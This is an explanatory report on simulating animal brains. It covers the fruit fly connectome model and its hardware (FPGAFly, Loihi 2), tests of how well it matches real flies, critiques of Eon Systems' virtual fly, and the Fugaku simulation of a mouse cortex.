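A brain model that controls a simulated body doesn't need to run in real time. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly that walks to food, grooms itself and eats. The computer calculates 15 ms of brain activity, then 15 ms of movement, and repeats. The virtual world pauses while the brain model runs, so slow hardware would delay the video without changing the behaviour. Eon Systems gives no running times, but notes that exchanging signals between brain and body only every 15 ms may be too slow for some behaviours. Another project, *A real fly brain*,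 runs integrate-and-fire neurons and a body in a browser tab, more slowly than real time.

### The whole nervous system on one cheap chip

Ye's FPGAFly design fits the male fly's 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections onto a single low-cost Gowin FPGA. The chip runs at 80 MHz, which is slow compared with a desktop processor. To simulate the fly in real time, it must update every neuron and deliver all the spikes that are due within 8,000 clock cycles for each 0.1 ms step. This requires updating about 21 neurons per cycle on average.

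Memory was the main obstacle. The chip itself holds 6.27 megabits. Even at one byte per connection, the connection table would take 205 megabits, so it sits in separate memory on the circuit board. That memory is slower, with a peak of 2.56 GB per second, but the chip reads a neuron's connections only when the neuron spikes.

The chip has to read and rewrite the state of every neuron at every step, whether or not it spikes. In the obvious format, each neuron's state takes 41 bits: 18 for its voltage, 18 for its synaptic input and 5 to count down the silent period after a spike. The traffic is then

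$$166{,}700 \times 41 \text{ bits} \times 2 \times 10{,}000 \text{ steps per second} \approx 17 \text{ GB per second}$$

where the 2 stands for one read and one write. This is 6.7 times what the external memory can deliver, so the states had to stay on the chip. At 41 bits each they come to 6.83 megabits, slightly more than the chip has.

Ye reduced each neuron's state to 24 bits by removing combinations that can never occur. A neuron in its silent period always has a voltage and an input of zero, so the chip needs to store only the countdown. A neuron's stored voltage never exceeds the threshold, because crossing it makes the neuron fire and reset. FPGAFly therefore uses 22 of the unused numbers above the threshold for the 22 steps of the countdown. Other unused codes mark neurons whose values fall outside the normal range, and the chip stores those values in steps eight times as coarse.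 The 24-bit design needs 270 of the chip's 340 memory blocks, compared with 438 for the 41-bit version.

With the coarser steps, only about 42% of spikes occur at exactly the same time as in the 41-bit version, because small rounding differences grow in a network full of loops. Firing rates differ by 0.07 to 0.23 spikes per second on average, but the population's overall activity is almost identical. When Ye showed the model 10,000 handwritten digits and used a trained readout of 554 neurons to classify them, the answers from the two versions matched for every digit.

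However, matching answers are weak evidence that the network is behaving properly, because the trained readout could recognise digits even when the network's activity was badly distorted. Ye also tried a simpler 24-bit format that just gave each number fewer bits. It suppressed 62.6% of the spikes, yet the network classified 87.82% of the digits correctly, compared with 86.91% for the 41-bit version.

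The other memory saving concerns spikes in transit. A spike takes 1.8 ms, or 18 steps, to reach its targets, and the chip has to store it until then. When a neuron fires, FPGAFly stores a single 64-bit record of where that neuron's targets are in the connection table, and looks them up when the spike is due. The alternative is to store a separate entry for every target, up to 11,200 for one spike. A neuron stays silent for 22 steps after firing, longer than the 18-step delay, so it never has more than one spike in transit. This limits the queue to 1.27 MiB, compared with 195.2 MiB for separate entries. In tests, the method cut traffic to the external memory by 54.5 to 57.9%, and the results were bit-for-bit identical.

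One note is enough only because the model gives all of a neuron's connections the same delay, which is one of its simplifications.

FPGAFly takes 86.83 ms on average to simulate 100 ms, only slightly faster than real time, but the slowest of 2,000 tests with digits as input took 93.05 ms. A steady white image made it fall behind real time. Occasional white images among black ones raised the time to as much as 117.03 ms, though the chip caught up as soon as the image turned black again. Five of 28 artificial patterns took more than 100 ms at least once. The time depended on the arrangement of the bright pixels as well as their number. For one pair of patterns with the same number of equally bright pixels, the chip fell behind in 49 of 200 tests when the pixels were bunched together and in none when they were scattered.

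The chip can briefly fall behind real time even when it processes a digit. In a detailed simulation of the chip, 7.93% of the 0.1 ms steps for one digit took more than the 8,000 cycles available, and steps with less activity made up the time. That doesn't matter when the answer is due every 100 ms, but a robot that needs a signal at every step would sometimes get it late.

### Why measured wiring is harder to run

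Larger brain models usually have random wiring, and their results can make the fly model's look unimpressive. A standard test network represents the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. It has half as many neurons as the fly but 12 to 20 times as many connections. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a real-time factor of 0.044 for this network on four Graphcore chips, which were built for machine learning, and lists a factor of 0.27 for an earlier run on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

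Their network averaged about 3.2 spikes per second per neuron, or 960 million deliveries of a spike to a target per simulated second. At 5 spikes per second per neuron, the fly's brain has only about 75 million, but the 12 Loihi 2 chips took more than 20 times as long to process them. The chips and software differ too much to attribute the gap to the wiring alone, but there are several reasons to expect real wiring to take longer to simulate.

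A fly brain's measured connections must be stored, because no rule can regenerate them. Ye lists a 2018 design that simulated between 20 million and 2.6 billion neurons in real time on a single FPGA. It used 1 ms steps and generated its connections from repeating patterns. FPGAFly has less than a hundredth as many neurons as the smallest of those networks, but it needs external memory for its connections.

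Another is that the wiring is uneven. The male fly's neurons have 154 outgoing connections on average, but the most connected one has about 11,200. If the same connections were distributed at random, the most connected neuron would have only about 210. On FPGAFly, a single spike from the real fly's most connected neuron takes 6,400 to 8,000 of the 8,000 cycles in a time step, even with its targets divided equally among the seven processing units, because each unit needs four or five cycles per target.

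Random wiring gives every core a similar share of the connections, so Schöfmann and colleagues could assign neurons to cores in turn and predict each core's memory use before building the network. For the fly, Wang and colleagues had to count connections as well as neurons and stop filling a core when it reached any one of its limits. Software written for random networks may not be able to load a measured one. Golosio and colleagues listed loading existing connectomes among the remaining challenges for the GPU version of NEST.

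Random networks are not easy to run either. Schöfmann and colleagues explain that processors simulating simple neurons spend most of their time waiting for data. The fly's wiring also has some advantages, such as the repeated weights that let it fit on 12 Loihi 2 chips.

Solving these problems for a brain as small as the fly's takes engineering effort but not a large computer. Faster simulation still helps with experiments that need thousands of runs. The screen of 200 neurons that took 500 hours of thread time at the original speed would take about seven and a half hours at the later Brian 2 speed, and between five and six minutes on Loihi 2, excluding the time to record spikes. Hardware no longer limits anyone who wants to run this simple model. Making the model more faithful depends more on measuring the synaptic strengths, delays and background activity it leaves out than on faster hardware.

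## How closely does the fly model reproduce a real fly?

The fly model runs on a laptop, but we can conclude that a laptop is enough to simulate a fly's brain only if the model behaves like the real brain. Researchers have tested this by stimulating chosen neurons in the model and comparing the response with a living fly's, and by connecting the model to a simulated body. Stimulating neurons has often given clearer evidence, because a simulated body can move like a fly even when the brain model controlling it is wrong.

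### Feeding and grooming

Shiu and colleagues tested their model on two behaviours whose circuits biologists already partly understood. For feeding, they activated the model's taste neurons and looked at which other neurons fired, including MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis. For grooming, they activated the model's touch-sensitive neurons from the antennae. In a real fly, these neurons excite a circuit ending in descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and the fly then brushes its antennae with its front legs.

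Researchers compared some of the model's predictions with published results and tested others in living flies. In the new tests, they used optogenetics to make chosen neurons respond to light, then switched those neurons on and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model was correct on 91% of 164 predictions, or about 149. The model also led to the discovery that taste neurons called Ir94e inhibit feeding. In a companion study, Sapkal and colleagues used it to identify circuits that make a walking fly halt.

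The 91% figure mostly reflects predictions such as whether activating one neuron makes another fire. A model can get many of these right even if its firing rates or timing are wrong, and they cover a small part of what a fly does. Shiu and colleagues set the model's one adjustable constant to produce MN9's basic response to sugar, so that response is not an independent test of the model.

Later projects repeated some of the tests. Asis ran 13 of them on the modified model that learns odours. The model reproduced eight results fully and three partly, and failed to reproduce two. One failure probably occurred because the model omits connections with fewer than five synapses, and the other is unexplained. Asis also ran five of the tests on the originally released model, which passed four.

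*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* describes a harder test, in which the same constants had to work with a different fly's wiring. The team wrote down the criteria for passing, then stimulated 15 pathways with known roles. They repeated each test in a rewired network, where every neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners. A pathway passed only if it matched the living fly and stopped working after the rewiring.

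Seven pathways passed, four failed, and the other four gave partial or ambiguous results. Among those that passed, for example, sugar neurons made MN9 fire, bitter taste suppressed that response, and neurons that detect approaching objects excited the giant fibre, which triggers an escape jump. With the rewired connections, MN9 and the giant fibre stayed silent. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input.

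Even the tests that counted as passes showed only a rough match. MN9 fired at only 1.9 spikes per second when the team drove the sugar neurons at 200 spikes per second, and driving them at 100 produced no firing. In Shiu and colleagues' original model, 100 is enough for about 80% of MN9's maximal firing. Water-sensing neurons alone did not excite MN9. They do in the original model, and water makes a thirsty fly extend its proboscis.

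Some of this disagreement may come from the wiring maps. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that two reconstructions of the fly's compass circuit can differ about as much as the circuits of two individual flies, and that these differences break trained models of the circuit.

One of the pathways that passed would also steer the fly the wrong way. Activating the neuron DNa02 on one side makes a real fly turn towards that side. In the model, activating it increased the drive to the legs on that side, as the criterion required, but in the simulated body this turns the fly in the opposite direction.

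### Training a model of the visual system

Where Shiu and colleagues fitted one constant, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) fitted 734 in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types from the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with about 1.5 million connections. They kept the synapse counts and signs fixed. They used training to set a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate well over a million values. They also divided CT1 into many compartments, whereas an LIF model reduces this large neuron to one voltage.

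The team trained the model on clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film, and none of the training data came from neurons. A small second network used the model's activity to estimate how each part of the scene was moving. The computer then adjusted the 734 values and the second network to reduce the error in those estimates.

The models needed about 250,000 rounds of training before they performed well on new clips. Each round used four clips of 792 ms, so training one model took about nine days of simulated vision. The team trained 50 models, which comes to about 15 months of simulated vision if all of them ran for that long. Training on a second of vision also takes more computing than just simulating it, because the computer has to work back through the time steps to find how each value affected the error.

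The models' predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond to brightening and others to dimming. The median prediction of this preference was right for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established it. The models also identified the two known families of motion-detecting neurons, T4 and T5, and which of them responds to bright edges and which to dark ones. They were wrong about at least one cell type, Tm4, for which they predicted the opposite of the real neuron's response to a flash of light.

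However, the wiring and the task still allowed more than one solution. In some models, neurons called T4c responded to upward motion, as they do in the fly. In others, they responded to downward motion or had no preferred direction. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group did best, but its error was less than half a percent below that of the downward group. One measurement of T4c in a living fly is enough to identify the correct group, and in that group two of T4c's input neurons also respond correctly.

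Lappalainen and colleagues then tested which information the predictions depended on by removing some of it. With random values instead of trained ones, the wiring still predicted which neurons prefer brightening and which prefer dimming, but it predicted their response to motion poorly. Training worked about as badly as random values when all excitatory cell types had to share one group of settings and all inhibitory types another. That is a problem for the whole-brain model, where all neurons have the same constants. This simplification may matter less for feeding than for detecting motion, which depends on small differences in timing between neurons.

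### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released its video of a virtual fly beside a display of flickering neurons. Its chief executive, Andregg (2026), credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy" in the announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. That figure appears to be the brain model's score on the 164 predictions. Shiu and colleagues obtained that score without a simulated body, so it does not measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

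Much of what the viewer sees comes from outside the connectome. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published physics model with 87 joints. To make it walk, Eon Systems slightly modified existing controllers trained to imitate real flies. The brain model supplies only simple commands. Activity in the neuron oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and other neurons start grooming or feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons like these. Eon Systems did not simulate the nerve cord, where roughly 15,000 neurons turn the descending neurons' signals into detailed leg movements.

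The fly model's engineers chose by hand how strongly each virtual stimulus excites the sensory neurons and how much each descending neuron changes the virtual fly's movement. They included the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, but describe its activity as "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on the virtual fly's behaviour.

Eon Systems acknowledges these limits in its technical post. It adds that the model largely lacks internal states such as hunger, and that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Andregg also notes that the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories.

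*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the brain model were replaced by a simple script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when it reached sugar and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body's controllers can turn noisy or badly timed commands into regular steps, which hides errors in the brain model. The foundation wants modellers to compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's, including when the fly is not performing a task.

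Andregg responded to the criticism by saying that uploading comes in different levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that, by that standard, the brain model was already a partial upload before anyone gave it a body. Philip Shiu, the brain model's first author and now Eon Systems' head of engineering, is more cautious. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he agrees that the fly is not a full copy and suggests calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

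### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon Systems' announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that a simulated body's ability to walk is weak evidence that the model reproduces a real fly. *The digital sphinx* (2026) combines a simulated fly body with the connectome of *C. elegans*, a nematode worm with 302 neurons.

The fly body's 148 sensors measure the angles of its legs and trunk and how fast those angles are changing. The team fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, ignoring the neurons' real functions. The signals then passed through the worm's wiring, and an artificial neural network converted the activity of its motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The team trained only this last network, using deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase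 a reward. Here the reward was for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies.

The result walked realistically, with natural joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, so the trained network must have supplied whatever was specific to walking. Ye's digit test had a similar weakness because it also relied on a trained readout.

Brunton's team and Eon Systems connected the brain to the body differently, but in both cases the ability to walk came from outside the connectome. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon Systems did it. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested using such a network as a control, to see whether it produced the same behaviours.

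The sphinx itself was not compared with a randomly connected network. Its paper asserts that such a network would have worked equally well, but one of the three reviewers for the journal eLife replied that the team should have run the experiment. Two reviewers also questioned whether the worm's wiring was irrelevant, since crawling and walking are both rhythmic and the trained network may have used a rhythm that the worm's circuit naturally produces. One of them suspected that the worm's connectome would do worse at a task such as navigating by sight, and asked how the team could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known it from the start.

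In September 2026, people connected video games to the male fly's connectome, and the same doubts apply to these projects. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* describes a version of Doom in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons, neural activity operates the controls, and damage to the player activates two dopamine neurons. In a Super Mario 64 project, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. Mineault explains that some of the projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome or train through the connectome itself, which makes the measured wiring irrelevant. The male map includes the nerve cord, so a model can in principle control a body through the fly's own motor neurons, but Mineault still considers a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome a research-level problem.

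### Navigation with rewired controls

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* comes closer to such a loop and includes the control that the sphinx lacked. It puts a model with no trained parts into the NeuroMechFly body. One fixed rule turns odours and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and another turns the firing of leg motor neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources behind walls.

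| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron's connection counts and signs unchanged | 18% |
| Mushroom body (the fly's odour-learning centre) disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| The fly's own leg commands replayed with its senses off | 2% |

The measured and rewired networks used the same body and rules, so the difference between 95% and 18% must come from the wiring. This difference is much better evidence for the connectome than a realistic walk would be. It does not show that the simulated legs move by the same mechanism as a real fly's, because the second rule generates the gait and specifies which neurons steer. That rule can't represent walking backwards, so the team couldn't properly test the neurons that trigger it.

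The result of comparing the fly's wiring with a random network also depends on how the random network is built. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a network with the fly's wiring that learned to control a body. Its sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity, while a random network trained in the same way had nearly uniform activity. But the random network matched only the total numbers of neurons and connections, not the fly's mixture of heavily and lightly connected neurons, so the comparison can't show whether the exact wiring matters. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that, in a fly larva, the number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determined the size of the overall response, while the exact wiring determined where inputs went.

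Some newer work also compares a model's internal activity with that of living flies. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports on a model that researchers from the Janelia Research Campus presented at the 2026 Society for Neuroscience meeting. They connected each of the simulated fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to sensory neurons. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons produced activity similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons while it walked forward made it turn. The model relies on machine learning, so comparing it with a version whose connections have been rewired would be just as useful here.

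### What the model leaves out

Some of the failures have known causes. In a real fly, for instance, the giant fibre triggers a jump by exciting a motor neuron through both chemical and electrical synapses. The connectome shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, 0.5% of the motor neuron's input, and in the model the motor neuron doesn't fire. In the study that included the navigation test, adding an artificial connection equivalent to 104 chemical synapses on each side made the motor neuron start to fire. At 208, it fired once for every spike in the giant fibre.

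Leaving out electrical synapses also distorts how the models respond to odours. Asis's model has 44 excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, where odour signals first enter the brain. In a real fly, some excitation there spreads through electrical synapses. With only chemical synapses, these neurons made all odours look nearly the same. The groups of cells that responded to two different odours had an average overlap of 0.96, where 1 means identical. Asis made these neurons inhibitory, which reduced the overlap to 0.06 but left only 0.7% of Kenyon cells active, and then made the inputs to the Kenyon cells eight times stronger. Making them six times stronger instead would have roughly halved the learning effect. The navigation model also gave realistic odour responses only after its developers reduced the output strength of a similar group of neurons to 15%.

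A connection's sign can also be wrong. In a real fly, a neuron called APL inhibits Kenyon cells and keeps their activity sparse. In the navigation team's model, APL excites them because the software that predicts neurotransmitters misidentified APL's transmitter.

Other errors may come from the unmeasured synaptic strengths and from giving every neuron the same constants.

When the navigation team added background activity by giving every neuron random input at 2 spikes per second, MN9's response to sugar fell from 1.9 to 0.35 spikes per second and no longer passed the test. But the steering neuron DNa02 became more realistic. It now reduced the drive to the legs on its own side, which turns the simulated fly in the correct direction, although the effect narrowly missed the team's threshold.

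The model also omits the slower effects of neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin. A real fly reacts differently to food when it is hungry, but the model doesn't represent hunger, so the same sugar signal always produces the same response apart from random variation.

The original model lacks plasticity, the change in synapses with experience. For the odour training, Asis added plasticity to 18,674 connections between Kenyon cells and the neurons they signal to. The model has no pain sensors, so Asis supplied the punishment by activating dopamine neurons directly. The model couldn't learn from rewards because sugar didn't activate its reward neurons.

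People disagree about how much these inaccuracies matter, including in the comments under *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. One commenter argued that brains tolerate a lot of noise, so a model with many small errors might still behave correctly. Another replied that this works only if the errors are independent. Leaving out a whole signalling pathway affects many neurons in the same way, and the model may seem accurate until it is tested in a situation where that pathway matters. The giant fibre is an example. In the model, it responds correctly to an approaching object, but the simulated fly never jumps because the electrical synapses are missing.

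## What hardware does a mouse cortex or a whole mouse brain need?

For the fly, missing measurements are now a bigger obstacle than computing power. A mouse needs far more computing, especially if the model includes the branches that LIF neurons leave out. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented the largest such simulation, a model of the mouse cortex, in November 2025. It has about 9 million multi-compartment neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, and it ran on 145,728 nodes (individual computers) of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. GeekWire reports that each simulated second took no more than 32 seconds to compute.

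### Building a cortex without a connectome

The largest dense map of mouse wiring covers one cubic millimetre, so the team had to generate its network from data that don't show which individual neurons are connected. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) names two sources, both from the Allen Institute in Seattle, which led the project with the university. The Allen Cell Types Database holds electrical recordings and reconstructed shapes of individual neurons. The Allen Connectivity Atlas shows which brain regions send fibres to which others.

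*Brain Modeling ToolKit* (Dai, Gratiy and colleagues, 2020) describes the software that turns such data into a network. The modeller specifies the types of neuron, the number and location of each, and rules for connecting them, based for example on cell type and distance. The software then creates the individual neurons and connections and saves them to files. Building a network can take a lot of computing, so it helps to do it once and load the files for every run. Kuriyama's team built the cortex with an extension of this software and ran it with a simulator called Neulite. Neulite keeps network building separate from simulation, so a user can build a network on a local machine and copy only the finished files to the supercomputer.

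The neurons are what the Allen Institute calls perisomatic models. According to the Institute's *Computational Modeling*, modellers reconstruct the shape of a real cell and adjust the model until it reproduces the firing pattern recorded from that cell. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the project, told GeekWire that each neuron in the cortex model has hundreds of compartments. The Japanese version of the university's release adds that the neurons have 15 types of ion channel and a changing calcium concentration.

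These neurons are still simplified. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* explains that a perisomatic model has its main ion channels around the cell body and a short artificial axon (output fibre) in place of the real one. Its branches therefore mostly just pass current along. In many real cortical neurons, the branches also have active channels and can produce local spikes. A perisomatic model leaves these out, so it takes less compute to run than a model with active channels in every compartment.

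The model's wiring is plausible for a mouse cortex but isn't copied from any one mouse. The public version of the building software places each synapse at random on the receiving cell, within the modeller's rules. The number of synapses is also uncertain. The model has about 2,900 per neuron, while the mapped cubic millimetre has about 4,400. At that ratio, 9 million neurons would have 39 billion synapses instead of 26 billion.

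Generated wiring may also have made the model easier to run. A few very heavily connected neurons caused much of the trouble in fitting the fly connectome onto chips. Wiring generated from connection rules can lack such neurons, so a measured mouse cortex might not divide among nodes as evenly as the model did on Fugaku.

### Dividing the work among the nodes

The network averages about 62 neurons and 178,000 synapses per node across 145,728 nodes. Fugaku has 7.6 million processor cores in 158,976 nodes, or 48 per node, so each core has an average of 1.3 neurons.

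*CerebroSim* describes how *Neulite* ran the cortex simulation in parallel at three levels, using message passing between nodes, threads within each node and vector instructions within each core. A vector instruction applies one operation to several numbers at once.

The team needed about 145,000 of the nodes for speed, not memory. Each node's 178,000 synapses would take up about 4.5 MB at 25 bytes each, the upper figure used earlier for point-neuron software. A synapse on a branching neuron needs more, because the computer has to track its position and how its current rises and fades. But even at 100 bytes each, the synapses would take up only 18 MB of a Fugaku node's 32 GB. At that size, the synapses of the whole cortex would take up 2.6 TB, which about 80 nodes could hold.

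The nodes also have to exchange spikes. In the Fugaku run, the team did this with a standard operation that collects the spikes from every node and sends all of them to every node. A neuron with 2,900 outgoing synapses can have targets on at most 2,900 nodes, or 2% of the total, so an average spike doesn't need to reach at least 98% of the nodes.

The amount of data is still small. If the neurons fire at 5 spikes per second on average and each spike takes 4 bytes to identify, every node receives about 180 MB per simulated second, or less than 6 MB per second of computing time. The nodes probably spend more time waiting than transferring data, because the exchange can't finish until the slowest node has sent its spikes, and at least one of the 145,728 nodes is nearly always slow.

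*CerebroSim* also credits the team with strong scaling to more than 150,000 nodes, meaning that the same network runs faster when divided among more nodes. Strong scaling is hard to achieve because each node's share of the work shrinks while the time needed to coordinate the nodes doesn't. This scaling is probably the project's most important result, because nobody could be sure beforehand that software for branching neurons would still work well at 62 neurons per node.

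Adding nodes may not speed up the simulation much further. If each neuron has to stay on one core, a node with 62 neurons and 48 cores has two neurons on each of 14 cores and one on each of the other 34, which are idle about half the time. A machine with 187,500 such nodes, 29% more than the run used, could give every neuron its own core. This would at best double the speed, to about 16 times slower than real time, and any additional nodes would go unused. Going faster would require faster cores or dividing individual neurons among cores, which some simulators can do. A cortex of detailed neurons can therefore be too slow for real time even on a machine with plenty of unused computing capacity.

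### How much of Fugaku's speed the simulation used

Kuriyama and colleagues reported that their simulator ran at 7.13 petaFLOP/s on 152,064 of Fugaku's nodes, in a benchmark separate from the cortex run. That is about 1.7% of those nodes' share of 442 petaFLOP/s, the figure usually given for Fugaku, which comes from a benchmark of dense arithmetic, a task that suits supercomputers very well. It is 1.4% of the nodes' share of Fugaku's theoretical peak, about 537 petaFLOP/s. *CerebroSim* attributes the simulator's figure to the cortex run and gives it as 7.31, apparently with two digits swapped. The cortex run used 6,336 fewer nodes, and its arithmetic speed may have been different.

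Such a low percentage is not unusual for brain simulations. With multi-compartment neurons, it happens because the voltage in each segment depends on the voltages next to it, so simulators usually solve the equations from the tips of the branches to the cell body and then back out. Each step needs the result of the one before, which makes it hard to use the vector hardware fully.

We can compare the run with an estimate based only on FLOP/s. A Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes very roughly 1,000 operations per simulated millisecond. If each of the 9 million neurons has 300 compartments, simulating them in real time takes 2.7 petaFLOP/s. Updating 2,900 synapses per neuron every 0.1 ms, at five operations each, adds 1.3 petaFLOP/s. The total of 4 petaFLOP/s is about 1% of what the nodes in the cortex run can reach on the dense benchmark, and less than the simulator sustained in its own benchmark.

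By this count, the cortex simulation should have run faster than real time, but it ran up to 32 times slower. The count may be too low, since a simulator might use shorter time steps or need more operations per compartment. The nodes may also have spent much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Dividing the model's operations by the machine's peak speed therefore underestimated the run time by a factor of thousands. The theoretical estimates for mouse and human brains use the same method, although mostly for simpler neurons.

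Still, 32 times slower than real time, or about half an hour for a minute of cortical activity, is fast for this type of model. Arkhipov told GeekWire that very detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The difficulty for most researchers is that this speed requires nearly all of Fugaku.

### What the simulated cortex did

A video from the Allen Institute shows the simulated cortex in a resting state, with neurons flashing as they fire. It displays only 1% of the neurons because showing them all would make the picture unreadable. The simulation also calculates the voltage and the flow of ions in each compartment, which nobody can record across a whole living cortex.

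Resting activity is a modest test. It shows that the network can keep firing without going into something like a seizure, which is not trivial for a network with 26 billion synapses. But many different networks can do this, so it is weak evidence that this one would respond to a sight or a sound as a mouse's cortex does. Researchers put the fly model to a harder test by checking its predictions in living flies.

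The cortex model isn't ready for such tests. Arkhipov says it lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and a detailed representation of sensory input, among other things. The public version of Neulite accepts only a constant current as input, so users would have to add support for spikes from simulated eyes or whiskers. Arkhipov also warns that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or inaccurate.

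The Allen Institute and the university hope that scientists will use such a model to study how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages networks. On its models page, the institute more cautiously describes the run as a proof of concept. That seems right, because the run shows that existing hardware can simulate a cortex of branching neurons but not that the model's neurons and connections are accurate.

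### The price of detail

An earlier Allen Institute model helps show how much more compute the extra detail takes and what it adds. In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues published a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes. It has about 230,000 neurons of 17 classes in six layers. The team built two versions with the same connections, one with multi-compartment neurons and the other with only point neurons.

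Even the detailed version consists mostly of point neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 52,000 detailed neurons in a central column with a radius of 400 micrometres, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons that provide realistic input to the cells at the column's edge. The detailed neurons are copies of a much smaller set. *Building and simulating a biophysically detailed network model* (Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues, 2018) describes drawing about 51,000 cells from just over 100 models of individual neurons.

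Unlike the whole-cortex model, this one received visual input. A set of filters imitated the signals that the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, sends to the visual cortex. The Allen Institute's *Scientists recreated part of the mouse brain on a computer* (2020) reports that the team showed the model movies.

Dai and colleagues explain that the detailed and point-neuron versions can use the same files, which list which cells connect and where on the receiving neuron each synapse sits. Only the detailed simulator uses the synapse positions. Generating the network takes around 100 hours on one processor, or more with complicated rules, and the work can be divided among many processors.

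The Fugaku run took 32 seconds per simulated second on 145,728 nodes with 48 cores each, or about 25 core-seconds per neuron. At that rate, the 52,000 detailed neurons in the visual cortex model would need roughly 360 core-hours per simulated second. The best comparison for the point version is the standard test network of 77,000 LIF neurons, which took 0.27 seconds per simulated second on one RTX 4090 graphics card. A network three times as large might take a little under a second on the same card. These estimates are extrapolated from other networks and very different hardware, but the gap is so large that they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that the detailed version needs a cluster and the point version would probably run on a gaming computer.

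*Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* describes a detailed model of 10,073 neurons from the mouse's motor cortex, in which one type of neuron has more than 700 compartments. One simulated second took about two hours, or 7,200 times slower than real time, on a supercomputer with 64 nodes and a peak of 5.16 petaFLOP/s. A single run probably used only part of the machine, because the team ran more than 100,000 simulations, which would have taken nearly 23 years one after another at two hours each. The model has about an eighth as many neurons as the 77,000-neuron LIF network but runs more than 25,000 times slower.

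Billeh and colleagues found that the two versions of their visual cortex model had similar distributions of firing rates, at least for the questions they studied. For those questions, a modeller could use the point-neuron version, which needs less computing. This is some of the best evidence available that point neurons may be good enough for part of what a cortex does, though two networks can have similar firing rates and still process information differently.

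Answering other questions requires simulating the neurons' branches. An electrode in the cortex picks up a combined signal from currents entering and leaving nearby cells at different places, and a model neuron reduced to a single point can't produce such a signal by itself. The Allen Institute later used the visual cortex model to simulate these recordings, and got a better match with living mice after adding feedback from a higher area of cortex. The detail helped reveal a missing input that might have been hard to notice from firing rates alone.

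### From the cortex to the whole brain

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, so around 60 million lie outside the cortex. If these were as demanding to simulate as cortical neurons, a whole brain on the same 145,728 nodes would have about 480 neurons and 1.5 million synapses per node, and one simulated second would take a little over four minutes. Memory would still not be a problem, since each node's synapses would take only 150 MB even at 100 bytes each.

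The actual compute needed could be lower, because most of the neurons outside the cortex are granule cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Granule cells are tiny and have only a handful of short branches and inputs, so each needs far fewer compartments than a typical cortical neuron.

The cerebellum also contains some of the hardest neurons to fit on a node. A Purkinje cell, which has an enormous tree of branches and collects signals from granule cells, can receive more than 100,000 synapses, over half as many as an entire node handled in the cortex run. If the simulator had to keep that neuron on one core, every other core might have to wait for it. Simulating a whole brain would therefore pose a new problem in dividing the work, even though the average load per neuron would probably be lower.

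Modellers would also need many more types of neuron. The Allen Institute says its collection of neuron and network models covers the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex. The cerebellum, brainstem and other regions contain cells with different shapes and channels, and modellers need recordings from each type to fit a model to it. They must also connect the regions in the right loops. *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model* (2023) linked spiking models of the cortex and three other structures to a simulated mouse body. The simulation ran on several computers, including Fugaku, connected over the internet.

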